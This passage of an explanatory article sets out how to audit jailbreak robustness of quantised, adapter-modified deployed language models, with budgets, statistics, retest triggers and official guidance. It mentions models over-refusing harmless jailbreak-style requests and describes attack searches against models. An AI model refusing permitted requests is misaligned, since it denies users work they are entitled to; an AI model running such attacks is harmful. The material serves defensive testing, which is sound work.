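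### Repeated replies, human labels and harmless requests

One reply per prompt is enough for the paired comparison, even at a temperature of 0.7. To measure the average rate with a fixed number of replies, an auditor should spread them over as many prompts as possible, because extra replies to one prompt reduce only the noise from sampling replies. Measuring ASR@N requires as many replies per prompt as the attacker gets attempts, or fewer if the auditor estimates the rest.

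Ten replies to each of 100 prompts are not 1,000 independent results, so the auditor can calculate the difference between the builds for each prompt, average the differences, and resample whole prompts to get a confidence interval. The auditor can also use a mixed model, which estimates how much prompts vary in difficulty. In AI 800-3, a 2026 report on benchmark statistics, NIST applied mixed models to results from 22 frontier language models and found that this method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

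People should then label a sample of replies without knowing which build wrote them. In the paired test, the most useful replies to read are those where the judge's labels differ between builds, plus a random sample of the rest. That random sample shouldn't be too small. In the invented test, the judge labelled both replies harmless for 294 prompts. If people read 25 of those pairs, each pair represents about 12 prompts, and one harmful reply the judge missed moves the estimated shift by 2 points. Reading 100 pairs reduces this to half a point.

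The auditor should also decide in advance when to stop trusting the judge. Kaya set a minimum of 0.60 for Cohen's kappa between the judge's labels and the human labels. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when two sets of labels match exactly. It was only 0.50 and 0.52 for two of the three models, so Kaya gave the human labels priority in that test.

The auditor also needs harmless requests, including some written in the style of a jailbreak, because a build that refuses everything would pass every test described so far. Quantisation made Kaya's Llama refuse more of these harmless jailbreak-style requests, but it can also reduce refusals. The original Qwen3-4B refused 21.0% of them, and its 4-bit copy refused 8.6 percentage points fewer.

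### A full audit and a cheaper one

Suppose a company runs a customer-service chatbot on an open model with 8 billion parameters. The chatbot uses a 4-bit copy of the model with one adapter, a temperature of 0.7 and top-p sampling at 0.9. Anyone can use the chatbot, and the company closes an account after 100 suspicious messages. The auditor therefore assumes an attacker with 100 attempts per request and no access to the company's files.

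The auditor prepares four builds, all with the company's system prompt and sampling settings:

- the base model at full precision, without the adapter (the original);
- the base model at full precision, with the adapter;
- an 8-bit copy with the adapter (the null build);
- the 4-bit copy with the adapter (the deployed build).

The last two builds run in the company's serving software. Comparing the second build with the first shows the adapter's effect, and comparing the fourth with the second shows the effect of 4-bit rounding. The null build helps separate the effect of rounding from that of the change in software.

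| Stage | Calculation | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Trial run | 20 prompts × 4 builds | 80 |
| Paired comparison | 600 jailbreak prompts × 4 builds | 2,400 |
| Harmless requests | 500 prompts × 4 builds | 2,000 |
| Plain harmful requests, repeated | 100 requests × 100 replies × 2 builds | 20,000 |
| New attack searches | 100 requests × 100 attempts × 2 builds | 20,000 |
| New replies to the prompts found | 200 prompts × 10 replies × 2 builds | 4,000 |
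| **Total** | | **48,480** |

The stages with two builds use the original and the deployed one. Repeating the plain requests provides a baseline for the searches.

At the speed of Kadadekar's tests of small models, generating and judging these replies would take about 100 GPU-hours, plus the computation for the attacking model. People might read 300 replies from the paired comparison and up to three flagged replies for each request on which an attack appeared to succeed, which would add at most 1,200. At a minute each, reading them would take up to 25 hours.

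Suppose attacks in the paired comparison succeed 40.0% of the time against the original, 44.2% against the full-precision model with the adapter, 43.8% against the null build and 45.0% against the deployed build. The deployed build is 5 points worse than the original, and with the counts in the earlier example, the difference could exceed 8 points. Most of the rise seems to come from the adapter, so switching to 8 bits would probably not help much. However, each difference has a margin of about three points, so the split between adapter and rounding is uncertain. Retraining the adapter or reducing its strength would produce a new build, which would also need testing.

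The auditor reports the rates with their intervals, the counts b and c, ASR@1 and ASR@100, the search budget, the judge's errors, and any failed runs or changes of plan. Publishing harmful replies or working jailbreaks could help attackers. Kaya released the code and every label, listed by prompt number, but withheld the models' replies to harmful prompts.

With a small budget, the auditor could use only the original and the deployed build:

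| Stage | Calculation | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Paired comparison | 300 jailbreak prompts × 2 builds | 600 |
| Harmless requests | 100 prompts × 2 builds | 200 |
| Plain harmful requests, repeated | 80 requests × 10 replies, deployed build only | 800 |
| New attack searches | 20 requests × 50 attempts, deployed build only | 1,000 |
| **Total** | | **2,600** |

This smaller version needs about a twentieth as many replies as the full test. With 17% churn, the paired comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 6.6 points, and can show equivalence only to within about 7 points. Feng and colleagues' method can estimate ASR@100 from the repeated replies. Even if all 20 searches fail, such a search might still succeed on as many as 14% of requests. The smaller version can't separate the adapter's effect from rounding's, but it can find a large loss of safety in the system that customers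 use.

### When to test again

An audit applies to one configuration at one time. Some changes call for a new audit, while others need only a short check:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New base model, quantised file or adapter, or a different adapter strength or merging order | The whole audit |
| Higher temperature, or looser top-k or top-p limits | Paired comparison, repeated replies and attack searches |
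| New system prompt, chat template or filter | Paired comparison, harmless requests and attack searches |
| More attempts allowed per user | Repeated replies and attack searches |
| New serving software or hardware | Short check, then more if the results differ |
| New judge | Rescore the stored replies and check a sample by hand |
| Newly published attack | A search with that attack |
| No announced change to a hosted model | Short check at regular intervals |

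For a short check, the auditor can resend 130 of the original prompts to the service and compare the new labels with the stored ones. If 17% of labels differ, the check has an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point shift. It won't reliably detect smaller shifts, so a series of passes doesn't prove that nothing has changed.

Attackers also improve while the model stays the same. Clymer and colleagues propose that testers keep looking for weaknesses after release, using social media, black markets and new jailbreak methods as real users would. Under their proposal, the developer must respond before its estimated risk exceeds a preset limit. Official advice on monitoring is less developed. NIST (2026) held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after deployment and heard repeated calls for more guidance.

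### Who can test what

No single party sees the whole system, unless one company develops the model, adapts it and runs the service:

| Party | Can test | Usually can't test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The original and the quantised copies it releases | Other people's copies, adapters and settings |
| Host | The exact build it serves, with its software and filters | System prompts and adapters that customers keep elsewhere |
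| Adapter author | The adapter on a named base, at several precisions and strengths | Other adapters that users load with it |
| Operator | The complete combination, as customers use it | Separate parts of a model behind someone else's API |
| Outside auditor | Any of these, if the owner gives access | Hidden weights, filters and version changes |

The operator that puts the parts together should make sure someone tests the combination. The operator may be the host, a company using the host's service or an individual running a downloaded model. NIST advises companies that adapt or deploy a model to treat the developer's information as a starting point for managing the risks of their own deployment.

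Developers can make testing a deployed model much easier by publishing their test prompts and the label for each one. An operator could then check that its own copy of the original model gives similar results, and focus most of its testing on the deployed build. Adapter authors can help by naming the exact base model, precision and adapter strength they tested.

Outside auditors can check for mistakes that the other parties have little reason to look for, but they may need legal protection because some providers' terms forbid benchmarking. NIST suggests that developers promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety researchers who follow their disclosure policy. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree not to retaliate against independent external evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service.

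### What official guidance says

Official guidance supports testing under realistic conditions, and its most direct advice on quantisation comes from the International Network. The Network tells evaluators to document the provider and any known serving details, because providers can serve the same model with different quantisation and materially different abilities. It also asks them to justify their sampling settings, run several trials per question and check automated judges against human judgements. However, this guidance mainly concerns capability tests and explicitly excludes adversarial testing of safeguards, including automated refusal tests.

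NIST's draft guide covers attacks on safeguards and recommends testing whether a well-resourced team can misuse the model "in a realistic deployment context". It also suggests testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards and as part of a finished product. It suggests documenting evaluations, including the inference parameters, in enough detail for others to reproduce them. The guide is voluntary and applies only to models with at least tens of billions of parameters, which would exclude the 8-billion-parameter chatbot.

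A more recent NIST draft, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), names deployers, developers and outside evaluators as the draft's main readers. NIST asked for comments by 31 March 2026 and expects to produce guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later.

Under the EU code, a model with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards may count as a different version. Signatories agree to evaluate a model under conditions that match its expected use, and to test its safeguards against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. They also report how scores compare across model versions and evaluation settings. They must update their safety report if a material change undermines its reasoning, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. The code's examples of such changes are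 further training, new tools and more computation at the time of use. Quantisation isn't among them, but it would fit the general wording if it made a model much more willing to help with dangerous requests.

The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models count as posing systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. A firm that puts a 4-bit copy of a small open model on its website would not normally be one of them.

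The UK AI Security Institute has published a five-step set of principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. As Clymer and colleagues apply them, a developer first specifies the attacker and the harm to prevent, then describes the safeguards. The third and fourth steps cover the evaluation, and the fifth combines the evidence into an argument that the risk is acceptable. In their example, this argument depends on the tested safeguards being a "conservative proxy" for the deployed ones, meaning the deployed system is at least as hard to misuse as the tested one. By that standard, an auditor can't rely on a full-precision test for a 4-bit copy until someone shows that the copy is no easier to misuse.

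### Cost and endless configurations

The full audit may be too expensive for most operators. Attack searches and repeated replies account for about 90% of its 48,480 replies, so a small operator can start with the paired comparison and a few searches, and do more only if the results look bad or the possible harm is serious. This smaller audit's 2,600 replies would take five to six GPU-hours at the speed of Kadadekar's tests. Human reading may then cost more than computing, but cutting it would be a mistake because an unchecked judge can make a safe build look unsafe, or the reverse.

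A developer that releases weights can't test every configuration, since anyone can create a new build the next day. It can test the most common formats and state which ones it tested, but it can't say how robust the others are. An operator has fewer configurations to test because it decides what its customers can use. It can fix the quantised file, limit the temperature, allow only approved adapters and switch off any option it can't test. If it offers one quantised file with either of two adapters at either of two temperatures, it has four configurations to test instead of hundreds.

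Kaya suggests that people who can't run an audit reduce the risk by using 8-bit quantisation where memory allows. The evidence covers only three small models, though, and 8-bit quantisation doesn't address the effects of adapters or sampling.
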